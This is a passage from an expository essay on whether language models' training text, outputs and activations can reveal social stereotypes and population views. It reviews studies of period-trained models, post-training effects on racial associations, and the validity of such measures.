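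Brunet and colleagues checked the estimates by removing sets of articles and retraining. Predicted and actual changes agreed almost perfectly, with an r² of at least 0.985. Removing articles at random hardly ever changed the score significantly, but removing 1,000 chosen articles, 0.07% of the total, reversed it from an effect size of 1.14 to a value that linked science with women. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most also reduced the effect size in vectors from a different algorithm, word2vec, from 1.35 to 0.11.

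Most of the influential articles made sense. A list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all men, strengthened the association, as did obituaries of male scientists. An article about unequal pay and recognition for women in astronomy was among those that weakened it most, because although it reported discrimination, it put words for women near words for science. Some influential articles contained none of the test's words for science or the arts, only synonyms, so a search for sentences that mention both "he" and "physics" would have missed them.

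This is strong evidence that the association came from the text, but it also shows that a score can depend on a small part of that text. Many of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists. A rare word's position depends on few neighbouring words, so a handful of articles can move it a long way. Because the score could reverse while nearly everything the newspaper had printed about men, women and science remained, it is a poor summary of what the newspaper's writers had in common.

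The same kind of tracing is much harder for a large language model. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes TrackStar, a method that uses gradients to search the training text of a model with 8 billion parameters. TrackStar beat earlier gradient methods at finding both documents that state a fact and documents that affect the model's prediction of it. Ordinary keyword search was still better at finding documents that state the fact, partly because documents can influence a prediction without stating the fact. The documents that state an association and those that influence it would probably differ even more for social groups, since few documents state outright that nurses are women. No published study appears to have traced a group association in a large model back to particular documents.

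### Tuning models on one decade's novels

Instead of removing text, researchers can add some. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, collected 593 bestselling novels published between 1950 and 2019 and tuned a separate copy of each of three models on each decade's books. They then gave the models sentences to complete, such as one about the chief executive of a company where the speaker has an interview. GPT-4 sorted the answers by gender, race, religion or sexual orientation. The figures for Llama 3 70B, in per cent of 50 answers to each prompt, include these:

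| Novels from | Chief executive is a woman | Chief executive is a man | Person defacing a monument linked with Islam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8 | 60 | 22 |
| 1960s | 4 | 50 | 34 |
| 1970s | 8 | 62 | 18 |
| 1980s | 4 | 62 | 36 |
| 1990s | 12 | 36 | 26 |
| 2000s | 12 | 36 | 38 |
| 2010s | 22 | 42 | 48 |

The remaining answers fell into other categories or none. Madhusudan and colleagues connect the rise in women executives to third-wave feminism and the rise for Islam in the 2000s to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The rise in women executives is fairly steady from the 1980s on, though only from 2 answers out of 50 to 11. The rise for Islam is much less regular. Chance could easily have produced the increase from 26 to 38%, which is a difference of six answers, and the model tuned on novels from the 1980s had already reached 36%.

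The researchers argue that the associations come mainly from the novels, because three different models gave similar answers after being tuned on them. For example, all three made the nurse a woman about 70% of the time. But models trained on web text tend to link nurses with women anyway, so these three could have agreed on this before tuning.

Two other results suggest that the tuned models kept much of what the original model had learned. When the researchers tried to train word vectors on the 1950s novels, they found that the word "CEO" never appears in them. They present it as an advantage that a model tuned on those novels can still complete a sentence about a CEO, but to do so it must be drawing partly on what it learned before tuning. The same model also described a mathematician as Black in 28% of its answers and as White in 20%, which is unlikely to reflect American bestsellers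 from that decade. For the model tuned on 2010s novels, the figures were 6% and 10%, so it was also less likely to mention race at all.

### Anachronism in modern models

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested more directly whether a modern model can leave the present behind. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and had it continue them in the same style. A second model, trained to date prose, then estimated when each continuation had been written. To compare these dates with those it gave to real passages, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is built from the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

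JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m), where m = ½(p + q)

The score is 0 when two distributions are identical. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example passage and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples did not help. Most of the continuations looked like twenty-first-century prose. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006, and a version of GPT-4o mini fine-tuned on about 2,000 period passages scored 0.002.

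Human readers could still tell the difference, although tuning had solved the problem by that measure. The researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time, including descriptions of places outside Europe that turned into generalisations about race. They tuned GPT-4o mini on some of these and had it answer questions based on the others. Experts then tried to pick out the authentic passage when it was shown with three models' answers. They chose the authentic passage 56% of the time and the tuned model's answer 30% of the time, compared with 25% for each if they had guessed.

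An earlier version of the test, in which experts judged each answer alone, worked badly. The experts found it hard to decide, for instance, how ethnocentric an answer had to be to be plausible for 1914. A study of past group associations depends on judgements like this. Style gives little help with them, because a tuned model may write in the style of 1910 but still link groups and traits as a modern model does.

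### Training only on old text

The alternative is to train a model from scratch on text from before a certain date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did this with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English printed between 1700 and 1913. The training text is much narrower than the number of tokens suggests, since 97.68% of it comes from books in Harvard Library's collections, with a bias towards American publications.

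Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. TypewriterLM gave correct information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to journals and series that began before 1913. The library's catalogue gave every volume the date of the first, so later volumes were included by mistake. Such leaks were rare, affecting at most 0.6% of later events even by a lenient standard. But the researchers warn that modern social values could also have leaked in, and these are harder to detect than facts because they aren't tied to specific dates.

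In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three much smaller models on about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. To check that the models reflected their period, Kocur measured how well they predicted words from before and after 1918, in bits per byte. A model that gives a four-letter word a probability of 1/16 needs 4 bits for 4 bytes, or 1 bit per byte, and it needs more for a less expected word. The largest model needed about 3 more bits per byte for later words than for period words, while two modern Polish models showed no such gap. The largest model also dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince.

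When prompted with a period phrase meaning "the Jewish question in Galicia", the two larger models wrote antisemitic newspaper columns. One used a stereotype of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The other imitated a demographic report and gave contradictory figures three lines apart: 700,000 foreign Jews in the province, but only 82,000 Jews there in total. As Kocur notes, the prompt had named the topic, so this shows only that the models can produce such writing.

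Prompts that named no group are a better guide to how readily the model produces prejudiced text. Of the largest model's 2,577 continuations of these prompts, 12.4% mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of the continuations that did and judged three to be prejudiced. This suggests a rate of roughly 1% across all the continuations, but with only three cases the true rate could be several times higher or lower. Five modern language models used as judges gave rates of prejudice that differed by a factor of more than six, so automated judging was not a reliable substitute.

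Antisemitism in the models' output is what one would expect from Polish newspapers of the time, and a modern model's training is not an alternative explanation. But the training text is still a particular selection. Four fifths of it comes from one digital library in Kraków, and most of the documents are issues of periodicals. The prompt also strongly affects the models' output. With neutral prompts, the largest model mixed two period spellings in about the same proportions as its training text. After four sample passages that used only the older spelling, it almost stopped using the newer one. Associations measured after a few passages from one newspaper might therefore mostly reflect that newspaper.

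### Predicting the past and imitating it

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that period models and modern ones are good at different things. It tested models on 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. A model might have to say what an Indian nationalist historian would have written in 1922 about the origins of Western education in India. For open models, the researchers compared the probability of the authentic answer with the probabilities of wrong or anachronistic ones. The best was Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. When filling a gap in a passage, it gave the authentic answer the highest probability 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a Talkie model of the same size trained on web text.

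When models wrote their own answers, the ranking reversed. On a scale where an authentic answer scores 90 on average, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 for writing passages and dialogue, and the chat version of Talkie-1930 scored 32.9. Commercial models came close to the right decade in style but exaggerated what was strange about the past, putting too many "thees" and "thous" into the dialogue of nineteenth-century novels and making female characters too pious. Such exaggeration is a serious problem for anyone studying stereotypes, because it could come from modern ideas about Victorian women instead of from Victorian writing.

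A model's probabilities are more useful for this purpose than its imitations, because they can show how strongly the model predicts a given statement about women in a conduct book of 1910. A convincing answer shows only that the model can produce one. But Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model they tested yet predicts period text well enough for this kind of research.

### A test that nobody seems to have run

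All these studies of dated text measured what models write or which words they predict, and none recorded activations. No published study appears to have probed a period model's activations for group associations. The closest equivalents are word vectors trained on one decade's text.

Such a study would need at least two models that differ only in the period their training text comes from. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, point out that no available modern model differs from a period model only in its cutoff date. The web version of Talkie, for example, differs from Talkie-1930 in the kind of text it was trained on as well as the text's age. Researchers would have to train a matched pair, perhaps one on newspapers from the 1880s and the other on newspapers from the 1920s, with the same amount of each kind of text. They would also need to train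 several copies of each model from different random starting points, to measure how much the readings vary between models trained on the same text.

The best words to test would be those whose associations should have changed. Office clerks in the United States were mostly men in the 1880s, but by the 1920s many were women. The researchers could build a gender direction separately in each model, because two models' activation spaces do not line up, and compare where "clerk" falls in each model's order of occupations. If the training text determines a word's position, "clerk" should move towards the female end while "blacksmith" stays in about the same place. They could then check the shift against counts of men and women in the two sets of newspapers, allowing for changes in how common each word was.

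A further experiment could extend Brunet and colleagues' work on word vectors to activations, by removing the articles that mention female clerks and training again. This would be affordable at the scale of the Polish models, since training all three cost about $104. Their weights are public, as are those of TypewriterLM. Models this small may not represent groups as large ones do, but the experiment would show whether changing the training text changes the activations.

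Even a clear result would be evidence about the newspapers. Yakura and colleagues state that talking to a period model does not establish what people of the period believed. Their experiment used Talkie-1930 to study people today. Among the 240 participants, those who talked with Talkie-1930 became less inclined to think people in the past were more moral, compared with those who talked with GPT-5.5.

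### How post-training changes the reading

Post-training can bring in outside material even when a model's pretraining text is perfectly documented. Luo and colleagues note that companies and researchers often use modern models to write or grade post-training examples, which would give a period model modern habits. They therefore restricted the answers in TypewriterLM's post-training examples to words from its historical sources, plus a short list of function words. Post-training can also change a model's performance substantially. In the probability test of *Chronologic*, Talkie-1930's base version preferred the right answer on 44.0% of questions about knowledge and inference, while its chat version did so on 25.1%.

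In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined how post-training affects associations with race by comparing the base and assistant versions of Llama 3, which share their pretraining text. In some of their 9,232 prompts, they asked directly how far the model agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In others, they asked it to pair the words itself, as in the word association test that Bai and colleagues used. The percentages below are the share of Llama 3 70B's answers that linked black with weapons, guilt or negative words.

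| Prompt | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about the association | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pairing words with "black" and "white" | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Random pairing would give 50% in the second row. Post-training almost eliminated the bias in direct answers but made the indirect bias much stronger. However, when the pairing test used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the assistant linked the Black names with the negative words only 38.5% of the time. When the prompt made clear that "black" and "white" were colours, the figure was 93.6%, almost the same as with no explanation. The researchers took this to suggest that the assistant was treating the two words as colours and that its training to avoid racial bias was not triggered.

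To look inside, they turned to the smaller Llama 3 8B and activation patching. They recorded the activations for "black" and "white" in the pairing prompts and inserted them into a new prompt, which asked whether a masked word referred to race or color. They then calculated a score from the changes in the probabilities of the two answers, averaged over layers:

score = ΔP(color) − ΔP(race)

If the inserted activations raised the probability of "color" by 0.25 and that of "race" by 0.06, the score would be 0.19.

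| Words in the pairing prompt | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", unexplained | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white" as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names suggesting race | −0.038 | −0.345 |

In the assistant, the unexplained words looked just like colours and not at all like names. A second method, in which the model described its own activations, produced 74.4% fewer descriptions involving race for the assistant than for the base model.

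The results for the assistant are convincing, but those for the base model are harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues take its scores near zero as a sign that it represents both meanings. Yet it also scored near zero for names and for words explicitly marked as colours, where only one meaning makes sense. The base model may be bad at answering the question about the masked word because it was not trained to follow instructions. The test would then provide little evidence about what its activations represent. Inserting the activations of both versions into the same model, or training one kind of probe on each, would distinguish a change in the representation from a change in the ability to answer.

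Next, the researchers tested whether making the assistant represent race would reduce the bias. They took activations for "black" and "white" from a short text that labelled the words as race, and substituted these activations into the pairing prompts. The share of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The substitution worked best in early layers and did little or nothing after about layer 18 of 32. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated the ambiguous words as racial terms reduced biased answers more, to 42.4%. Tuning only the early layers had about the same effect, and also reduced biased answers to direct questions from 61.1% to 11.5%.

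These interventions support the idea that the racial meaning, once present, makes the assistant answer more cautiously, but they don't show that a distinct safety mechanism already existed to respond to it. The fine-tuning examples included statements about unequal treatment of Black and White employees, so they may have taught the model how to talk about race as well as when to recognize it. The smaller model is also an imperfect substitute for the larger one, which gave biased answers to only 8.1% of direct questions before any intervention.

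It is unclear whether the increase was in racial association. If the assistant treats "black" as a colour, pairing it with "revolver" may have more to do with the colour of guns, or with phrases such as "black mood", than with Black people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial, whatever produced it. That is a reasonable standard for judging an assistant's effect on its users, but it can't show that the model came to associate Black people more strongly with crime, and the result for names is evidence against that. GPT-4's perfect score for "black" and "white" in the test by Bai and colleagues may also partly reflect the words' use as colours. Post-training could account for some of the increase by making the model's answers more consistent, so that a weak preference shows up in nearly every reply.

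Whichever explanation is right, two models with the same pretraining text gave very different results. A researcher who recorded only the assistant's activations for "black" would find mostly the colour meaning, and might conclude that race was a minor theme in the text. An assistant's activations therefore don't reliably show what it learned from its pretraining text, even when that text is public. The base model is better evidence about the text, although it is harder to prompt with questions. Comparing the two models' activations on identical prompts would show which associations post-training had altered. Sun and colleagues studied only race, using two ambiguous words in one family of models, so the effect may differ for other groups.

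## The argument from a model's representations to a population's views

If changing a model's training text changes its activations in the expected way, the activations are good evidence about that text. Many researchers want to go further and learn what Americans think, or what people thought in 1910. An argument from activations to a population's views has to pass through six steps:

1. People hold views.
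2. Some of them write, and some write far more than others.
3. They write down some things and leave others out.
4. Someone collects part of what they wrote.
5. A model compresses the collection.
6. A researcher reads something from the model's activations.

Better probes and experiments with retrained models can improve only the last two steps. The first four happen before the model exists.

### Who writes

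Suppose that 10% of people write 90% of the text, and that 60% of these heavy writers hold a certain view, compared with 30% of everyone else. Then 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 30%, or 33%, of the whole population holds the view. If all the text reflects its writers' views, 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 30%, or 57%, of the text expresses it. Even a model that represented the text accurately would make this minority view look like a majority view.

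The 57% isn't enough to work out what share of the population holds the view, even if we know that a tenth of people wrote nine tenths of the text. That share could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the light writers and about 63% of the heavy writers held the view, to 95%, if all the light writers held it.

If researchers knew who wrote each text, they could solve the problem by measuring the 60% and the 30% separately and weighting them by the real size of each group. Cerina and Duch (2026) took a similar approach in *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*. They sampled social media accounts that had posted about the candidates before the 2020 US presidential election, and had a language model estimate each user's demographic traits and voting behaviour. They weighted the results to match each state's population and made a further correction because online samples are so unbalanced. Activations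 don't allow this weighting, because training merges everyone's text into one set of parameters and the text rarely comes with its author's age or income. Even if every author's traits were known, people who wrote nothing would still be missing.

Models seem to represent some people's views worse than others'. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* compared the answers of nine models with those of 60 groups of Americans. Every group's answers were closer to the general public's than any model's were. The groups that all the models represented poorly included people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. Some of these people may write less online, but the study didn't measure authorship, and post-training had also shifted the models' answers towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared countries and found that models'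 answers were most like those of people in Western, educated and rich societies.

The imbalance is easier to see in old text. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a post in the history newsletter Res Obscura, describes asking the period model Talkie 70 times about its profession, age and home. The answers overwhelmingly described men, often living in London, whose professions included physician, journalist, gentleman and compositor. A model's description of itself is weak evidence about who wrote its training text, but these are the sort of people who published in English in the nineteenth century.

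### Who writes about whom

When the view is about a social group, it also matters how much of the text comes from the group itself. Suppose members write 10% of the text about their group and outsiders write the rest, and that 80% of the members' text is favourable but only 40% of the outsiders' is. Overall, 44% of the text is favourable (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40%). This is 4 percentage points from the outsiders' figure and 36 from the members', so a model trained on the text would mostly learn how outsiders see the group.

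Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested for this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They argue that online text seldom identifies its author's group, so a phrase such as "a blind person" appears mostly in text about blind people, much of it written by sighted people. In studies with 3,200 participants and 16 identities, they collected answers from members of each group and imitations of those answers by outsiders. They also had four models, including GPT-4, answer as a member of each group. They used six measures of similarity to check whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the imitations.

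When asked what it is like to belong to the group, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. On questions such as what the person thinks about immigration, this happened in 15 of 48 comparisons for White people, 27 of 48 for people with impaired vision and 32 of 48 for non-binary people. In one answer, GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision and wrote that it might see immigration differently because it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border. The researchers found no such effect when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

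The result for White people is surprising because they presumably write much of the American text that models learn from. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely mention their own race because they see it as the norm, so others write much of the text that mentions it. The 10% in the example should therefore refer to the share of text naming the group that its members write, which can be small even when they write most of the text overall.

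Names partly avoid this problem, because people's names often appear next to what they have written. When the researchers replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, the answers were often closer to those of group members, though they still didn't fully match. Activations recorded for "Black woman" could likewise reflect mostly what others write about Black women, while activations recorded for names common among Black women could come closer to what they write themselves.

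### What people leave out

People tend not to write down what they think is obvious. This is called reporting bias, and it can make rare things look common. Suppose a town has 90 female nurses and 10 male ones, and the local newspaper mentions the gender of one in twenty female nurses but half of the male ones. On average, it will mention the gender of 4.5 women and 5 men, so most of the nurses whose gender it mentions will be men. But researchers can't assume that writers always behave this way. Ju, Ulrich and Williams searched Reddit threads and found almost no relation between how surprising a worker's gender was and how often people mentioned it.

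Likewise, an opinion that everyone shares may appear in print less often than one that divides people. For example, far more people write to newspapers about whether schools should feed children than to argue that parents should. This is a particular problem for anyone looking for social representations, which are shared by definition.

But people can reveal an assumption without stating it. Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022), in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, give the example of a British government policy that "unaccompanied asylum seeking children" should receive support. The policy expresses concern for the children, but the researchers think its wording also hints at distrust of asylum seekers. Word vectors and activations can both pick up such hints from the words that surround a term. Reporting bias is therefore a smaller problem for these methods than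 for a count of explicit statements. It is still a problem for claims about populations, because the strength of a hint depends on how people phrase things as well as on how many of them share the assumption.

### What survives collection and training

Someone then has to collect the text. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that models trained on old text represent surviving archives, which depend on who could read and write, which genres people used and what libraries kept. It presents claims about texts, discourse and populations as a ladder, in which evidence for a claim on one rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one.

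Training could also remove disagreement. Wang and colleagues argue that it flattens groups because models get a better score for producing the likelier text. This is doubtful as an account of next-word prediction. Suppose 60% of a group's statements support a policy and 40% oppose it, and a model gives supporting statements a probability of q. Its average loss is:

loss = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

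The loss is 0.67 when q is 0.6 and 0.98 when q is 0.9, so a model that exaggerates the majority gets a worse score. All four models in the study had been trained further as assistants, which may explain more of the flattening. Making the models choose words more randomly reduced the flattening but did not remove it. A base model's activations might preserve more of the disagreement than an assistant's answers do.

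### Text as a shared environment

Some psychologists would object to starting the argument from individual opinions. Durrheim and colleagues argue that word vectors measure bias in a language community as a whole, and describe the environment of meanings in which people think and act. On this view, unequal authorship need not be an error. If a tenth of people write nine tenths of what everyone reads, 57% is the correct figure for how often readers encounter the view, even though only 33% of people hold it.

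People encounter this environment early. According to *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, many of the familiar associations between groups and traits also appear in children's books, television shows and speech to children. Durrheim and colleagues describe a study of 20 social categories, including Muslims and unemployed people. Warmth and competence were positively correlated both in word vectors and on implicit tests, although the stereotype content model predicts no correlation or a negative one. This agreement is less impressive than it would be if the two axes were independent, because evaluative axes in word vectors tend to overlap, which could produce a positive correlation by itself.

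The "bias of crowds" model applies a similar idea to the Implicit Association Test. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), who proposed the model, defend it in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*. They point out that individual scores are unstable, while averages for places are stable and meaningful. In a study on 18 college campuses, students' scores on two occasions correlated at only 0.25, but campus averages correlated at 0.72. Counties where a larger share of the population was enslaved in 1860 have higher average bias today. Payne and his colleagues conclude that the averages reflect something about places, such as how unequal they are.

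Galvan and Payne (2024) extend the comparison to chatbots in *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism*. They argue that a chatbot and a person both pick up regularities from a biased environment, but that people blame the environment only in the chatbot's case. They also report that over 90% of white and Black Americans support racially integrated schools, while tests still find implicit bias in the population on average. If text reflects the environment, a model could contain strong racial associations even after stated prejudice had fallen sharply.

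Connor and Evers had argued in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* (2020) that implicit bias is a trait of individuals, which the test measures with a lot of error. Averaging removes the error and makes small real differences between places visible. A standard formula shows how strong this effect is. If a share k of the variation in scores lies between campuses, and researchers test n different students at each campus on each of two occasions, the expected correlation between the two sets of averages is:

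r = nk / (1 + (n − 1)k)

With k = 0.02 and n = 100, r is 0.67. Two students from the same campus would be barely more alike than two from different campuses, but the campus averages would look stable. Payne and colleagues accept this statistical point and say that the remaining dispute is about what to call the result. Stable averages fit both accounts, so they can't show whether text reflects an environment or the people in it.

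A more direct test is to compare people who read different text. In *Are You What You Read?*, Lynott, Walsh and colleagues (2019) did this with readers of two British newspapers, the *Daily Mail*, which generally opposes immigration, and the *Guardian*, which generally supports it. They counted how often words such as "migrant" appeared in the same documents as words such as "illegal" or "skilled" on each newspaper's website. They then built an Implicit Association Test from words that had more negative associations in the *Mail*.

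The 76 *Mail* readers had an average score of 0.91 and the 84 *Guardian* readers 0.79, where higher scores mean more negative associations with immigration. The difference was in the expected direction but not quite significant (p = 0.062). Among people who read their newspaper at least weekly, it was larger and significant. The scores overlapped heavily, and a randomly chosen *Mail* reader would score higher than a randomly chosen *Guardian* reader only about 59% of the time. Both averages were in the range that psychologists call strong, so the *Guardian* readers' automatic associations did not reflect their newspaper's position.

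The readers' politics differed much more. 59% of the *Mail* readers said they had voted to leave the European Union in the 2016 referendum, compared with 15% of the *Guardian* readers. People also choose newspapers that suit them, so the study can't show that the text caused even the small difference in scores.

Another problem for the environment view arises when the text is a model's training collection, because nobody reads such a collection. A widely read article may count no more in it than a post nobody read. People also learn about groups outside of text, at work and in their neighbourhoods. Activations could therefore reflect the collection accurately but be a poor guide to what any community encounters.

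### Text as a record of past minds

Text may be the best source on people who died long ago. In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools for behavioral science*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) propose giving psychological tests to models trained on historical text. They suggest that answers from these "faux individuals" could reflect the psychology of past societies, as quoted in Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* explains that such a model would have an advantage over historians. A historian studying the 1938 Munich Agreement can't forget the war that followed, but a model can be trained only on text written before the war.

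In an interview with Scientific American, Varnum suggested weighting the models' answers to allow for who wrote the text, or comparing them with other historical records. He said this would be a real challenge.

Suppose the educated tenth of a past society wrote most of the text, and the model correctly puts the share of them who held a view at 60%. The true figure for everyone else is 30%, but the model learned about them mainly from what educated people wrote, and puts it at 50%. Weighting each group by its share of the population gives 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 50%, or 51%, which is hardly better than the original 57% and still far from the true 33%. The correction gives the most weight to the group that the model represents least accurately. Other historical records can reveal such an error only if they don't come from the same educated tenth.

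### Distortions that come from the model

Some researchers argue that models add large errors of their own to those that come from the text. *Machine Bias* (2025), published in *Sociological Methods and Research*, compares how models and people answer opinion polls. On each topic the models' answers were strongly biased and varied little, and the bias changed randomly from one topic to the next.

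Unequal authorship would probably produce a different pattern. If a model had mainly learned the views of educated city-dwellers, it should resemble them on most topics, and researchers could try to correct for that. A bias that changes at random doesn't match the views of any group. Veille Omega's *Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024) reprints a seminar abstract that attributes most of this error to the nature of current models and not only to their training text. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* also found that models with generally liberal answers gave conservative ones on religion.

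Both studies measured the models' answers. Probes can predict a group's survey answers better than the model's own output does, so part of the machine bias may arise in the last step, when the model turns activations into words. Activations would then be a better source than answers, but they could still contain such errors.

*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* used 4 Rorschach inkblots and 8 abstract artworks, pictures with no established meaning. Some participants wrote down what the pictures brought to mind. Others predicted what members of two groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, would write. Two models did both tasks, answering the first as a member of each group. Another step used a language model as a judge to identify the group from the words alone. The table gives the judge's accuracy in per cent when it was GPT-4o mini. Chance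 is 50.

| Source of the words | Politics, own response | Politics, predicted | Gender, own response | Gender, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49.3 | 65.0 | 53.8 | 74.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.5 | 90.4 | 50.9 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 64.0 | 79.3 | 59.9 | 90.4 |

Republicans and Democrats saw much the same things in the pictures. People expected moderate differences between the two groups, and the models predicted much larger differences. The models' predictions also differed in content from what people wrote, and this "stereotype hallucination" persisted after the researchers fine-tuned models on participants' responses.

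The study's design may explain part of the contrast. Three hundred people made the predictions in each comparison, while each model answered the same prompt many times. Repeated answers from one source tend to be alike, which makes two groups easier to tell apart. The researchers tried to make GPT-4o mini's answers more varied by giving it individual participants' earlier answers, but only in the task about a person's own response. Both models are also small and old by current standards.

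The researchers suggest that models predict people well on familiar topics, where a culture has already settled what things mean and recorded it in text. On new topics, they think people's responses depend more on the individual, and models fall back on stereotypes. If so, activations would be least reliable while opinion is still forming, when researchers would most want an alternative to a survey.

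### Knowing a stereotype and believing it

The two sides often disagree less than they seem to, because one is mainly concerned with stereotypes people know and the other with opinions people hold. Most adults can describe the stereotype of the absent-minded professor, whether or not they believe it.

Text about a belief comes both from people who hold it and from people who don't. Suppose 20 out of 100 writers believe men make poor nurses and say so, 50 criticise or joke about that belief, and 30 never mention it. A measure based on which words occur together would treat 70 writers alike, although only 20 hold the belief. A large language model can represent the difference between asserting a claim and mocking it, but a researcher who records only its activations for the word "nurse" may not detect that difference.

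Durrheim and colleagues have good evidence that text contains the stereotypes a community knows. Bhatia and Walasek's results fit this, since word vectors matched answers to their question about how a person's culture regards a topic better than answers to their other direct questions. *Machine Bias* presents evidence that models can't reproduce the opinions people report in polls. These findings are compatible, because a model could have learned every American stereotype about Mormons and still fail to predict what Mormons think about a new tax.

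The proposal by Varnum and colleagues is harder to classify, because "the psychology of past societies" could mean what educated writers of the time took for granted or what most people felt. The first claim requires only that the text be typical of such writers, while the second requires a way to account for everyone who did not write.

The two sides could really conflict on one point. People use shared ideas about Republicans to predict how Republicans will see an inkblot, so the environment view might imply that a model would make similar predictions. The models in the free-association study did not. A defender of that view could reply that a culture has no shared idea of what Republicans see in a particular inkblot, so the models had nothing to learn. Repeating the experiment with familiar pictures would help settle this. If the models' predictions then matched people's predictions but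 not the groups' own responses, the models would have learned stereotypes about the groups rather than what the groups are like.

Researchers could test whether an activation measure responds to how familiar a stereotype is or to how many people believe it. They could write three versions of a text, in which the writer asserts the stereotype, reports that others believe it, or rejects it, and train a separate copy of a small model on each. If the measure showed an equally strong association between the group and the trait in all three copies, it would be responding to familiarity and could not support a claim about how many people believe the stereotype.

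### What a valid measure would need

Psychologists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence. In *Undesirable biases in NLP*, van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) recommend psychologists' methods to people who study language models. They distinguish a construct, what a researcher wants to know about, from its operationalisation, the imperfect stand-in the researcher can measure. An IQ score is an operationalisation of intelligence. They treat bias in a dataset and bias in a model as separate constructs. A population's view is a third, so evidence that a score measures one of them well doesn't show that it measures the others well.

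A measure first has to be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Models' answers to survey questions often aren't reliable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that trivial changes in a question's format often changed the answers more than real differences between cultures would. For activations, a researcher would need to reword the prompts, change the layer and, where possible, retrain the model, then check that the difference between groups is larger than the differences these changes cause. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that the model is itself a measuring instrument, so an unstable score may come from the probe or from the model.

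Word vectors tend to give reliable scores. Durrheim and colleagues describe a study in which "boyish" scored as masculine, but less masculine than "tough guy", in each of 25 retrained models. But a reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Van Loon and colleagues showed that scores for prejudice depended on how rare the names were.

Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures what it is supposed to. One part of it is convergent validity, which means that different measures of the same construct agree. An activation measure of what young Americans think should agree with a survey of young Americans. Different activation measures of those views should also agree with each other. For example, a semantic axis should give similar results to a probe, and a prompt that states someone's age should give similar results to one that only implies it.

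Another part is discriminant validity, which means that a score should agree better with measures of what it is meant to capture than with measures of something else. The made-up correlations below compare activations and surveys for two age groups across many questions.

| | Survey of under-30s | Survey of over-65s |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for under-30s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Activations for over-65s | 0.58 | 0.60 |

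The activations for each group predict the other group's views almost as well as their own group's, which suggests that they contain what Americans in general think. A prediction that ignores the group could predict both groups about as well. A researcher who calculated only the two correlations of 0.60 would miss this and report good agreement.

The more similar the groups really are, the higher the other two correlations should be. If the two surveys correlate at 0.90, activations that reflected only the under-30s' answers would still correlate with the over-65s' survey at about 0.60 × 0.90, or 0.54. The difference between 0.60 and 0.54 is hard to detect, so the researcher should choose questions on which the groups disagree. For views about nurses or Muslims, the researcher should also compare the score with workforce statistics, the frequency of those words and the number of recent news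 events, to make sure it doesn't measure one of those instead.

Research on regional bias shows such tests are possible. Payne and colleagues cite a 2019 study of average bias in American cities, counties and states. The averages correlated with the variables expected from theory and did not correlate with irrelevant ones.

To have predictive validity, a score must predict something the construct should affect. Durrheim and colleagues count the match between word vectors and the share of women in each occupation as evidence of predictive validity, but this match doesn't test whether the vectors measure anyone's beliefs. A better test would use an outcome that depends on what people believe, such as how often employers in a region reject applicants with Black names.

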